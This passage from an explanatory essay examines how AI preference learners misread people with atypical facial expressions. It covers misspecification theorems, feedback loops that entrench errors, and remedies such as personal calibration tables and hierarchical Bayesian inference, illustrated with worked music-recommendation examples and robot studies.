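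The two papers disagree partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the reward functions, while Skalse and Abate use a measure that depends on how each reward function ranks possible plans. Suppose one person values jazz at 0.01 and folk at 0, and another has the reverse. These two people are very close by the first measure but far apart by the second, because they want opposite things.

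This example also helps explain the result about small changes in behaviour. People with weak, opposite preferences act almost identically, so a tiny modelling error can make the learner confuse them. The mistake may do little harm to someone who hardly cares about the difference, so the theorem is somewhat less worrying than it sounds. That reasoning is harder to apply to the results about discount rates.

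The two papers also differ in their assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function best explains the data, but in most real problems several fit equally well. They also assume strong log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown that this usually holds, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward, while the reassuring theorem concerns the average over datasets. They acknowledge that a more probabilistic definition, or a narrower set of possible rewards, might soften their results.

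Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some errors are harmless even by their strict criterion. A standard noisy-rationality model can be completely wrong about how random a person's choices are and still rank plans correctly. Their analysis mainly describes learners with unlimited data, so collecting more data won't fix any errors that remain.

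The same guarantee does not carry over to User A, who is not just a noisier listener. It applies to a setting where extra randomness brings a person's choices closer to equal probabilities without changing which action is most likely. User A instead shows one reaction, a neutral face, more often, and the shared model treats that reaction as evidence of dislike.

These theorems all concern actions rather than reactions. People usually choose actions to get what they want, which limits how misleading their actions can be. A smile need not serve any goal, and a person could smile more at things they dislike. A wrong model of expressions is therefore probably at least as dangerous as a wrong model of choice, but nobody seems to have proved equivalent theorems for reactions. Berk's result covers both actions and reactions because it does not depend on where the data come from.

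### Reactions a person could not have given

A learner can also be wrong about what someone was able to do. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper catches their eye, and who never notices the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

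The researchers simulated people demonstrating routes through a grid containing lava, and varied which routes the person could choose from and which ones the robot assumed were available. In many cases, the mismatch did not change the robot's plan, and the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch. In one type, however, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. In the two most similar types, the averages were 0.23 and roughly zero, and the worst loss was 1.6.

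The harmful type combined two mistakes. The robot's list of the person's options included an excellent route they could not take and left out bad routes they could. The person chose the best route available, which could be the worst on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that they wanted to travel as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile, just as the shopper couldn't choose a packet they never saw, but the assistant treats the missing smile as though the person could have smiled and didn't. The analogy is imperfect because people don't choose most of their reactions, but it gives designers reason to ask what expressions the person could have made if they had loved the song.

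Freedman and colleagues note that some mismatches are easy to catch. If a person does something the robot's model treats as impossible, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe plan. A still face can't be caught this way because every expression model allows for some neutral faces.

### Will anything correct the mistake?

User A could correct the assistant's wrong belief by pressing "like" on a jazz song, if it gave that choice enough weight. But most people rarely give explicit feedback, and some may not realise that the assistant has drawn a conclusion from their face.

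Comparing options can sometimes help without any explicit feedback. The assistant infers that User A dislikes all music, but A's reactions look less negative to it when A likes the song. The gap in favour of dislike is 0.21 for music A likes and 0.53 for music A dislikes. If the assistant only had to decide which of two genres A prefers, and observed A's reactions to equally many songs from each, it would eventually get the right answer. The same is true for User B but not for User C, whose reactions look more positive for songs C dislikes than for songs C likes.

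The error can be corrected this way only if the assistant keeps playing both genres, which a system that acts on its estimates usually won't do. In the live *Robotaxi* sessions, for example, Cui and colleagues had the bus follow a plan suited to whichever reward ranking seemed most probable. If the bus wrongly inferred that its observer disliked picking up passengers, it would head for something else and detect fewer of the reactions that could correct the mistake.

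Suppose the music assistant drops a genre once the probability that the listener likes it falls to 20%. With User A, it will eventually drop jazz and every other genre A enjoys. It will rate a genre it has never played above A's favourites, because the probability for that genre is still 50%. Once a genre is dropped, A can no longer smile at its songs or press "like" on them. The probability stops falling because the assistant gets no new evidence, but the wrong decision stays in place for the same reason.

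The rule can also harm people who fit the shared model. If a jazz fan happens to frown at the first song, the assistant's estimate that they like jazz drops straight to 20%, and it stops playing jazz. Over any number of songs, about one in five jazz fans who fit the model will reach the cut-off through bad luck. Later songs would ordinarily have corrected most of these errors, so acting too soon can make a random error permanent. The loop works differently for User C, whose uncomfortable smiles at disliked music make the assistant play more of it.

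*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* describes a system of this kind used outside the laboratory, a robot that spent two months in preschool classrooms. Software measured how positive and engaged each of 34 children looked, and the robot used these measurements as a reward for learning how to motivate each child. The children learned new words. But the robot would have learned little from a child whose face stayed equally still whatever it did, and a child who smiled when nervous could have led it to keep doing whatever made the child nervous. The experiment was not designed to measure these effects, and there seems to be no published measurement of such a loop for atypical expressers.

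### Could a large model simply adapt?

One could reasonably object that these examples all use a crude learner with two fixed lists of percentages, whereas a large language model can change how it interprets someone within a single conversation. If User A writes "I love this, I just don't smile much", a good model can take that into account from then on. It may even infer this without being told if A stays expressionless while asking for more jazz. Such a learner does not apply one expression model to everyone, so the argument's first premise would be false.

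Chan and colleagues' result gives this objection some support. If it is often enough to learn roughly what kind of bias a person has, a large model might not need User A's exact percentages. The sixteen neutral faces are a clue, since they are too many for either standard pattern.

But user B's reactions to good music look exactly like a typical person's reactions to bad music, and no model, however capable, can tell from those reactions alone whether B dislikes the music or shows enjoyment differently. To adapt, the model also needs B's words, B's choices or some music it already knows B likes. It needs access to the reactions themselves, too. If separate software first converts a face into the word "bored" and passes only that word on, the large model cannot discover that the face was merely still. Anything it learns about A's style is lost at the end of the conversation unless the system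 stores it.

There seems to be no published test of whether current large models change how they interpret a person's smiles or silences after watching that person for a while.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested a preference learner that applies the same expression model to everyone on people with atypical expressions, and compared its conclusions with what they wanted. The research is spread across robotics, psychology and accessibility, so one could exist in a less obvious place. For now, the argument rests on evidence about how people's expressions vary, on the mathematics of learning from a wrong model, and on experiments about actions.

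Welch and colleagues describe the closest thing to a direct test, work with six autistic participants aged 13 to 16. The researchers measured bodily signals such as heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, instead of facial expressions, while the teenagers played computer games. Their models predicted liking, anxiety and engagement with an average accuracy of about 83%.

Each participant then played basketball with a robot arm that held the hoop and could behave in three ways. In one session, the robot chose its behaviour at random. In another, it used the participant's individual model to predict which behaviour they liked and adjusted as it went. Participants reported significantly higher liking in the session that used their model.

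This shows that a system can learn preferences from the reactions of people whose faces might mislead it. It doesn't show how much a shared model would have harmed them, because the researchers did not try one. They also measured success using a therapist's reports of how much the participants liked each behaviour, so if the therapist misread someone, the robot could have learned the same misreading and still scored well.

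*AdaptaFace* (2026) reports interviews with people with facial motor impairments who control devices with their faces. Their comfortable gestures were often subtle or asymmetrical and did not match the patterns the software relied on. "It doesn't really pick up my expressions unless I exaggerate them," one participant said. Because these gestures were deliberate commands, participants could see that the software had failed and try again. But someone whose spontaneous reactions are misread may notice only that the recommendations are getting worse.

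## A separate expression model for each person

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate expression model to each person instead of using a shared one. Developers call this personalisation, a term that covers at least three techniques for fixing different problems.

*Baseline subtraction* records a person's face or voice at rest and measures later reactions as changes from it. *Range rescaling* compares each reaction with how much that person usually moves, so a faint smile from someone with a still face can count as much as someone else's grin. These two methods affect only what the software counts as a smile. A *personal table* instead replaces the assumed probabilities that the learner uses to interpret a smile. It lists how often this person smiles, frowns or stays neutral at things they like, and how often at things they dislike.

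| Departure from the assumed pattern | Baseline subtraction | Range rescaling | Personal table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting face looks like an emotion | Repairs it | No help | Stops the error but recovers no information |
| Smaller range | No help | Repairs it if the camera can detect faint movements | Stops a missing smile from counting as dislike |
| Different movements for a feeling | No help | No help | Repairs it if the person is consistent |
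| Unusual speed | No help | No help | Repairs it only if the table also covers timing |
| Overlapping expressions | No help | No help | Stops the error but recovers no information |

A personal table therefore prevents the most errors, but it depends on what the software has already measured. If the camera registers a smile during every song, the table can only show that this person's smiles mean nothing. Subtracting the resting face first would let the software detect the real smiles.

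### Starting from the resting face

Baseline subtraction is easy because the person only has to sit still. *CMIS-Net* (2025), which is designed to detect agreement in listeners' nods and murmurs, cites research that treats an expression as a person's own neutral face plus an emotional component. On that view, subtracting the neutral face leaves the emotional component.

A neutral recording is also easier to get than an emotional one. In *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025) point out that provoking specific emotions takes time and can raise ethical and privacy concerns, and that experts often disagree about what the resulting faces show. But when they adapted a pain-recognition model to new people using only neutral video, it became biased towards "neutral" and recognised pain much less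 accurately than before.

They generated the missing expressions with a network that combined each new person's identity with expressions learned from other people. The model then adapted to both these generated images and the real neutral frames. This beat other adaptation methods on three collections of pain and stress videos. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) also adapts from neutral images, but it skips the image generation and adjusts only a few layers of a network, which takes much less computing.

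Borrowed expressions are of limited use for atypical expressers. If someone goes still when in pain, the composite will show their face with another person's grimace. The model learns what a typical grimace would look like on this face but has no example of how this person shows pain.

*Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes a system that animates digital faces from speech, compares three ways to recognize emotion in a voice. A generic emotion model did worst. Giving the model a neutral sample of the speaker's voice before each utterance helped, and retraining it on one to three labelled samples per emotion helped more. The retraining took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the retrained model still worked reasonably well on other voices.

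### How people adjust to one another

People seem to do something like range rescaling without being told to. In *Unsupervised Learning Shapes Emotion Categories*, Plate, Wood and Pollak (2018) showed faces ranging from neutral to angry to 91 children and 105 adults, and taught them where to put the boundary between the two. They then stopped giving feedback and showed some participants a different mix of faces. Those participants quickly shifted their boundaries to suit the new mix, so the same face could count as neutral in one mix and angry in another.

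The full paper is Plate, Wood and colleagues (2018), *Probabilistic Learning of Emotion Categories*. Its abstract, reproduced in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Seth Pollak, PhD* (2019), describes two further experiments in which participants saw several actors and formed a separate boundary for each. In *Children track probabilistic distributions of facial cues across individuals*, Woodard, Plate and Pollak (2022) found the same ability in children aged 6 to 10. In *Category Flexibility in Emotion Learning*, Plate, Woodard and Pollak (2023) had 69 children sort faces ranging from calm to upset and animals ranging from horse to cow. The children moved their boundaries further for the faces.

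The experiments show that people, including children, adjust to each person's expressions without needing labels, but not that adjusting makes them more accurate. Only the pictures varied, and the actors had no real feelings for participants to get right or wrong. The results therefore don't establish that software should do the same.

Adjusting to a person's range is only right if that person has roughly the usual mix of feelings. An assistant that rescales a listener's few faint smiles assumes that the listener enjoys about as many songs as anyone else, which is wrong if the listener is hard to please. The participants may have met the same ambiguity, since the mix of faces also changed their judgments of the actors' *traits*. Someone who often looks angry may have an expressive face or a bad temper, and an observer can't tell which from the face alone.

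### Calibrating with anchors

To fill in a personal table, the learner needs *anchors*, items whose value to the person is already known. It plays some songs the listener definitely likes and some they definitely dislike, and counts the reactions to each group. The estimated probability of a smile at a liked song is the fraction of liked anchors that drew a smile. The learner estimates the other entries the same way, then applies Bayes' rule with these figures in place of the shared ones.

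In 1979 Dawid and Skene addressed a similar problem in medicine with a method for estimating the error rates of several clinicians who assess the same patients. Each clinician has a table showing how often they give each possible answer, depending on which answer is true. A personal expression model has the same form. If the true answers are known for some patients, counting is enough to fill in the table. Otherwise, the method alternates between estimating the true answers from the clinicians' answers, with more weight on the reliable clinicians, and using those estimates to update each clinician's error rates.

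That second procedure doesn't carry over easily to music. Several clinicians can examine one patient, but only User A has User A's feelings about a song, so there is nobody to compare A with. A's face, voice and typing could perhaps stand in for separate clinicians. But the basic method assumes that their errors are independent given A's true feelings, and Parkinson's disease, for example, can flatten the face and the voice together.

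A closer parallel is *anchoring vignettes*, a survey method that King and colleagues set out in 2004. People from different countries may mean different things by "good health" or "a lot of say in government", so researchers also ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. If one respondent rates a character's health as "good" and another rates it as "fair", the researchers learn how each uses the scale and can adjust the respondents' answers about themselves.

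The adjustment depends on everyone understanding the vignette in the same way, and on people using the same scale for themselves as for the characters. Both conditions matter for reactions too. No song is equally good to everyone, so music anchors have to be chosen for each person, whereas a surprise gift or a small loss of money could work for nearly anyone. The listener also has to react to anchors as they would to new songs. An old favourite might prompt a smile of recognition that an equally good new song would not. A smile posed for a setup screen would be an even worse guide, since posed and spontaneous expressions can differ.

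### What the right table does for User A

User A's real percentages turn the assistant's 1.5% belief that A likes jazz into 90%, and the same correction rescues the other two users.

| User | Songs played | Belief that the user likes them, shared model | Same belief, user's own table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 liked songs | 1.5% | 90% |
| B | 20 liked songs | Under 0.001% | 85% |
| C | 10 disliked songs | 99.6% | 9% |

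User B is the striking case because the assistant could not have corrected its mistake from unlabelled reactions to good music, however many it had. Anchors make the correction possible because they include what B felt.

Using the right table for User A removes the bias, but A is still hard to read because A rarely smiles. On average, each of A's reactions to a liked song provides 0.11 units of evidence (the divergence between A's own two patterns), about one seventh of the 0.78 units from a typical listener. The assistant reaches odds of nine to one after about three songs with a typical listener and after twenty with A.

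Learning the table takes longer again. If a person smiles at a proportion p of liked songs, the standard error of an estimate from n songs is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For User A, p is 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² = 51 liked songs, or about two and a half hours of music. The table also needs data on disliked songs, and few people will volunteer to listen to 51 songs they dislike.

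This is the *cold start* problem. A new user has no history, and a table built too early can be worse than none. After ten liked anchors, there is a 20% chance that A has not smiled once. The table would then put A's chance of smiling at a liked song at zero, and the next smile would count as proof of dislike. (Designers usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count.)

The neutral faces are a less obvious source of error. Their true ratio for User A is exactly 1, but an estimate from 51 liked and 51 disliked anchors will typically be off by about 10%. That hardly matters for one neutral face, but over sixteen it compounds to a factor of nearly five, enough on its own to move the 90% to about 65% or 98%. The assistant has replaced a large systematic error with a smaller one of the same kind, which also grows with more reactions if the table stays fixed. It would do better to ignore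 reactions whose ratio it can't distinguish from 1, or to keep track of how uncertain the table is.

Calibration is also somewhat circular, because by the time A has identified 51 liked songs, the assistant knows a lot about A's taste from that list alone. Calibration is useful mainly when the person will use the system for a long time, or when the same table works for other things, such as films. Nobody seems to have tested how well a table learned on one kind of thing transfers to another.

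### Thirty-five children and a robot

The best-known attempt to personalise models for people with atypical expressions is *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018). Rudovic, Lee and colleagues recorded 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, during a 25-minute therapy session with a small humanoid robot. Cameras and microphones captured face, body and voice, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance and temperature. At least one of these sources was missing for nearly half of the data, for example because a child had turned away or refused the wristband.

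Five trained experts watched the recordings and rated how positive, aroused and engaged each child seemed, on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers trained one network on all the children to predict the average ratings. They then copied its later layers for each country, for boys and girls within each country, and finally for each child, and fine-tuned each copy on the data from that group or child.

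The personalised network estimated engagement significantly better than the shared one for 31 of the 35 children. It also estimated how positive the child seemed significantly better for 24 children and arousal for 23, but the improvement was significant on all three measures for only 15. Average agreement with the experts' ratings rose from 54% to 59%. Agreement fell for some children, including the two girls in the Japanese group at the level of the network fitted by gender. That level had only their data to learn from, so it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of the training examples.

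The results in the appendix show that personalisation helped most for children the shared network read moderately well. It made little difference for those the network read best or worst. Rudovic and colleagues think that the expressions of the children it read worst varied so much that the network needed more data from them.

The network also took in each child's scores on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale, in which a therapist rates 15 areas of behaviour, and these scores strongly influenced its engagement estimates. A therapist already has this information, but a music app with the same design would pressure users to disclose a diagnosis so that it could read their reactions correctly. The diagnosis might not help much, given how idiosyncratic autistic people's expressions were in the studies by Brewer and Keating. Asking "do you smile much when you enjoy something?" is less intrusive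 and more relevant, though some people with alexithymia may not know the answer.

### Whose reading the model learns

Rudovic and colleagues' network learned to predict five adult experts' judgements of each child. Nobody asked the children how they felt, and many of them might not have been able to say. If the experts mistook a child's still face for boredom, the personalised network would learn to repeat that mistake more faithfully than the shared one, and would score higher for doing so.

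This label problem affects any personal model that relies on observers. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) distinguishes the emotion a face expresses, the emotion an observer perceives and the emotion the observer feels in response. A coder's rating records the perceived emotion, and the child's own feeling may differ from all three.

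Observers also differ from one another. In the robot study, the experts' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.53 for how positive the child seemed, 0.52 for arousal and 0.61 for engagement. *PriorProbe* (2026) measured 55 people's prior expectations about facial expressions and found that these expectations differed substantially from person to person.

In *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries*, Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady (2026) measured how much a face had to change before each person noticed. Participants moved a slider through 100 generated images, from neutral to happy or sad, and stopped when the expression first looked different from a reference face. The stopping points varied considerably. Comparisons based on each participant's own stopping points felt more equally difficult than comparisons that used one setting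 for everybody, even a setting calculated from the whole group's answers. So individual calibration works for people who read expressions, and one could calibrate the coders as well as the children.

That would deal with one coder being stricter than another, as would averaging or Dawid and Skene's method. But if all five experts misread a child in the same way, all these methods treat their agreement as the truth. Rudovic and colleagues suggest that their network is more consistent and less biased than human coders, since its agreement with the ratings was 59%, while the coders' agreement with each other was 55%. The network may plausibly be more consistent, but its target was an average of five people's ratings, which is steadier than any single coder's and therefore easier to match. The comparison also could not reveal a bias the coders shared.

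The solution is to get labels from something other than another person's impression. For example, the observers of *Robotaxi* had money at stake, and researchers studying pain can record how much heat they applied. For a child with little speech, repeated free choices between toys would be better labels than an adult's interpretation of the child's expression.

### Borrowing from other people

Another weakness of Rudovic and colleagues' evaluation is that they split each child's session at random, so a moment in the test data could fall right beside one in the training data, with the child in almost the same pose. Shi, Groechel and colleagues (2021), including Rudovic, argue in *Toward Personalized Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robot Tutors in Long-Term Interventions* that this probably explains the improvement.

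Shi and colleagues used a stricter test. Four autistic children, about four and a half years old on average, played maths games with a robot at home over a month. The researchers labelled 19 sessions, more than eight hours in all. They trained models on a child's earlier sessions and tested them on the next one, which is how a real system would have to work. They compared a model trained only on that child, a generic one trained only on the other three, and a blend that minimised

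α × error on this child + (1 − α) × error on the others

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the child's own data count.

Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive or neutral moment above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Arousal | Positive or negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| This child only | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Other children only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
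| Blend | 0.92 | 0.86 |

A completely separate model for each child did worst on average, even though autistic children are supposed to be the people who need one most. The blend did best by a modest margin, mostly because it was better at recognising negative moments. With only four children, this is thin evidence, and the labels again came from adults watching video. But research on brain signals also supports combining shared and individual parts. *Mitigating Subject Dependency in EEG Decoding with Subject-Specific Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) gives each person a small set of adjustments on top of shared weights, which outperformed both a fully shared model and separately trained ones. *Anchoring Motion, Refining Trajectories* (2026) decodes movement from brain activity using one to ten labelled trials from a new person. Retraining only the later stage of the decoder was more reliable when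 trials were scarce, and retraining the earlier stage became more useful as trials accumulated.

*Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) reports a much larger gain, with 95.6% accuracy for personalised models and 69.9% for general ones. Some of that gap could be real, since people's bodies differ at rest and in how strongly they respond. *MuMTAffect* (2025) gives this as the reason that emotion classifiers often do much worse on people outside their training data. But Shi and colleagues' warning applies to any figure like this, so a personalised model has to perform well on data from another day.

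A person's expressions can also change over time. Parkinson's disease progresses, injections for facial palsy change muscle activity within weeks, and a tired person may smile less. A table that was right in spring can be wrong by autumn, and its earlier accuracy gives the system a reason to keep relying on it. Adding each new session to the training data, as Shi and colleagues did, helps if someone keeps supplying labels. But sessions from months ago then count as much as last week's unless the designer gives them less weight, which leaves less data to estimate from.

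### Brain signals from twelve people

A robot can also learn from brain signals instead of facial expressions. When someone notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used recordings from twelve people to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that the person had perceived an error, and the arm received more reward when that probability was low.

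By the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded when trained with only a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions, and its success rate was 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand. Decoding accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but barely above chance for some people.

Kim and colleagues trained their decoder on pooled data and tested it on people it had not learned from, so these results come from a shared expression model for brain activity rather than a separate decoder for each person. A follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, is harder to interpret. According to its methods section, each person's decoder learned from the other eleven people, but according to its description of the experiments, each decoder learned from that person's own data. In either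 case, brain signals sped up learning for nearly all twelve people. Success peaked at 37% when the signals had a moderate weight in the reward, compared with 22% without them, and fell to 14% at the highest weight tested.

Both studies replayed existing recordings of people watching another robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. They mainly show that a robot can learn from a noisy decoder. Noise is an easier problem than a decoder that mistakes someone's approval for disapproval and vice versa, which would keep rewarding the arm for its mistakes. Switching from a camera to an electrode would not rule this out.

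### Adapting without labels

Most people will never label their own reactions, and much recent work tries to do without such labels. *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) notes that they are often unavailable in practice.

*CLIP-AUTT* (Zeeshan, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) adapts its model to each person because a raised eyebrow may indicate pain in one person and nothing in another. Given a video of someone new, the system finds the short stretch where its prediction is most confident and adjusts its internal descriptions of 46 facial movements to make that prediction more confident. On ten unfamiliar people per dataset, accuracy rose from 78% to 81.5% for pain, from 66.5% to 80.8% for stress, and from 68.3% to 69.8% for hesitancy filmed on people's own devices. Among seven people listed from the stress recordings, accuracy after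 adaptation ranged from 64% to 100%, and for one of them a rival method was more accurate.

The average gains are respectable, but the method could work badly for someone like User A because it treats the model's most confident guess as a guide to the person. If the shared model already mistakes A's still face for dislike, making it more confident entrenches the error. Zeeshan and colleagues mention that this kind of confirmation bias often causes earlier methods of this type to drift. Their system discards its adjustments after each video, so a bad adaptation can't build up over months.

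Discarding them also helps privacy, because nothing about the person's style is stored. A personal table has to persist to be useful, and its contents are sensitive. It records how a person's face reveals what they like, which would interest an advertiser or an employer, and changes in it over the years might indicate an illness. Keeping the table on the user's own device would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder to pool data across people, which Shi and colleagues' best model depended on.

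## Inferring values and expressive style together

A personal table needs songs that the listener has already labelled as good or bad, and few people will label dozens of them. Joint inference needs fewer labels, and sometimes none. The learner treats both a person's values and their expressive style as unknown, then looks for the combination that best explains their reactions. For example, User A's sixteen neutral faces are evidence about how expressive A is as well as which songs A likes.

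The general method is *hierarchical Bayesian inverse planning*. Like ordinary inverse planning, it works backwards from behaviour to its causes, but it adds a level above the individual that describes how people vary.

### From a population to a smile

The learner starts with an account of where a reaction comes from:

1. *Population.* Expressive styles follow some distribution. Perhaps 90% of people react in the typical way and 10% have a muted face.
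2. *Style.* Each person has one of these styles and keeps it from song to song.
3. *Values.* Each person likes some things and dislikes others.
4. *Appraisal.* When something happens, the person judges it against their values and has a feeling about it.
5. *Reaction.* The feeling produces a smile, a frown or a neutral face, with probabilities that depend on the person's style.

The same event can produce opposite expressions because people appraise it differently. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the 2014 World Cup final, where the winning goal delighted Germany's fans and upset Argentina's. Reactions also depend on expectations. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes a gambling experiment in which people judged a player's feelings partly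 by how the winnings compared with the expected amount. Similarly, a listener might look disappointed by a decent song that follows a great one.

Ong and colleagues also give a formula for reasoning backwards from an expression to a person's beliefs and desires. In their version, the probability of an expression depends only on the feeling. A hierarchical learner makes it depend on the person's style as well:

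P(reaction | values, style, event) = the sum over feelings of P(feeling | values, event) × P(reaction | feeling, style)

The belief about both unknowns, called the *joint posterior*, is then

P(values, style | all reactions) ∝ P(values) × P(style | population) × the product over events of P(reaction | values, style, event)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to one. It then adds up the probabilities over all the styles to get a belief about values alone.

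The formula assumes that expressive style and values are unrelated, so someone who rarely smiles is as likely as anyone else to enjoy jazz. This assumption can be wrong, since a depressed person may both smile less and enjoy things less.

### What the learner concludes about User A

Suppose the music assistant models two styles, the typical one and User A's muted one, and starts by giving the muted style a 10% probability. It then records 3 smiles, 16 neutral faces and 1 frown from A.

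| Explanation | Belief at the start | Belief after twenty songs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical style, likes jazz | 45% | 0.02% |
| Typical style, dislikes jazz | 45% | 1% |
| Muted style, likes jazz | 5% | 89% |
| Muted style, dislikes jazz | 5% | 10% |

The assistant assigns a probability of 99% to the muted style and 89% to A liking jazz. The estimate for jazz was 1.5% with the shared model and 90% with A's own table, so joint inference nearly matches A's own table without any labelled songs.

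The neutral faces provide most of the evidence about style. Together they are about 1,800 times as probable for a muted listener as for a typical listener who dislikes the music. Once the assistant assigns a high probability to the muted style, the neutral faces no longer count against jazz, and the three smiles and one frown give odds of nine to one in favour of jazz.

People may do something similar with each other. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* proposes that judging how a person's mind compares with others narrows down what that person is likely to be thinking.

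The assistant's task is easier in this example than in practice because one of its two styles matches A exactly. A real learner would have only an approximate match.

### Partial pooling

Real styles differ by degree, so two of them are not enough. Suppose people smile on average at 60% of the songs they like, and the learner gives this average the weight of ten songs. After someone has heard n songs that they like, the learner estimates their smile rate as

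(10 × 60% + number of smiles) / (10 + n)

The estimated chance that a new user smiles at a song they like is 60%. For someone who has not smiled at any of ten liked songs, the estimate is 30%, whereas a table built from their data alone would put it at zero. After User A has smiled at 15 of 100 liked songs, the estimate is 19%, close to the true 15%.

This is *partial pooling*, in which each person's estimate combines their own data with the population's and relies more on their own as it accumulates. The learner can estimate how much weight to give the population average from how much people differ. If everyone smiled at nearly the same rate, the average should get far more than ten songs' worth of weight. When it is unknown which songs the person liked, the learner can count each song in proportion to the current estimated probability that they liked it, update those probabilities, and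 repeat.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) explains that too much pooling across people biases the estimate for an individual, while too little makes it unstable. The blend that worked best for the four children in Shi and colleagues' study was a simple attempt to balance these two problems.

This stability makes estimates less accurate for atypical expressers. After twenty liked songs and three smiles, the estimate for User A is 30%, twice the true rate, because the population average pulls it up. A population model with a separate cluster of muted people would do better, since it could pull A's estimate towards that cluster. The clusters that Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues found are a reason to try this, because a single bell curve would describe them badly.

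### Desires from a photograph

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason backwards in this way from facial expressions to beliefs and desires. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. Grace either wants John to live or wants him to die, and she believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned what happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

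The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian model:

P(belief, desire | action, outcome, both reactions) ∝ P(reaction to the outcome | belief, desire, action, outcome) × P(earlier reaction | belief, desire, action) × P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The earlier reaction is Grace's facial expression before she knows the outcome. When a story had no earlier reaction or no action by Grace, the researchers dropped the corresponding term.

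Other participants supplied the numbers for the right-hand side. In the first experiment, 57 people rated the prior plausibility of each combination of belief and desire, and 45 rated how plausible each face would be for someone with that combination. The model's answers correlated at 0.954 with a third group's inferences, and the correlation was at least 0.95 in the later experiments.

Participants recovered Grace's desire from one photograph in all eight versions of the story, but her belief in only two. When they also saw her earlier reaction, they rated the correct combination of desire and belief above the others in all eight. That desires are easier to infer than beliefs matters for preference learners, which are mostly used to infer desires.

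The high correlations show that the model predicts what people infer, but Grace is fictional and has no real desires, so they can't show whether people infer correctly. The 45 raters' pooled answers form a shared expression model that doesn't account for Grace's own style. If a real Grace smiled out of nervousness at terrible news, both the participants and the model would tend to infer that she had wanted John dead.

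One result shows that such inferences closely follow the observer's expression model. Wu and colleagues assumed that Grace would look surprised when events contradicted her belief, and made her photographs to match. But the raters hardly distinguished the cases where surprise would be appropriate from the others, and the people making the backward inferences largely ignored the surprise in her face.

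### A preference and an efficiency level for each agent

Hierarchical models of individual differences have gone further with movement than with emotion. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled simple agents moving around a grid towards objects. Each agent has its own preferences among the objects and its own efficiency β, which controls how directly it moves:

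P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action for reaching the goal)

At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and at high β it nearly always takes the best step. The learner starts with a prior for both unknowns, watches an agent for eight trials, and then judges whether a ninth is plausible. If the agent wandered in earlier trials, the learner lowers its estimate of β and reads less into each detour.

The model was correct on 99.7% of the preference tasks, while three neural networks scored between 26% and 48%. With irrational agents, the model scored 96.6% and the networks scored between 50% and 74%. The networks did slightly better on a few simpler tasks.

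Efficiency, β, determines how strongly an agent's behaviour reflects its preferences, just as style determines how strongly a face reflects them. β cannot be negative, so an agent may be clumsy but never systematically heads for what it dislikes. This assumption lets the learner infer a preference from repeated choices of the same object. The equivalent assumption for faces would be that nobody smiles more at things they dislike, which is false for User C.

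The model also handles goals an agent cannot reach by removing them from the options and rescaling the remaining probabilities. A similar step might help a listener who cannot smile. If smiles are removed from the music assistant's shared model, the probability of a neutral face is 75% when the listener likes the music and 56% when the listener dislikes it. A neutral face then becomes mild evidence of liking, with a likelihood ratio of 1.35 instead of 0.6.

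### Inferring a bias along with a preference

A learner can also infer a specific bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates people who choose where to eat and may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

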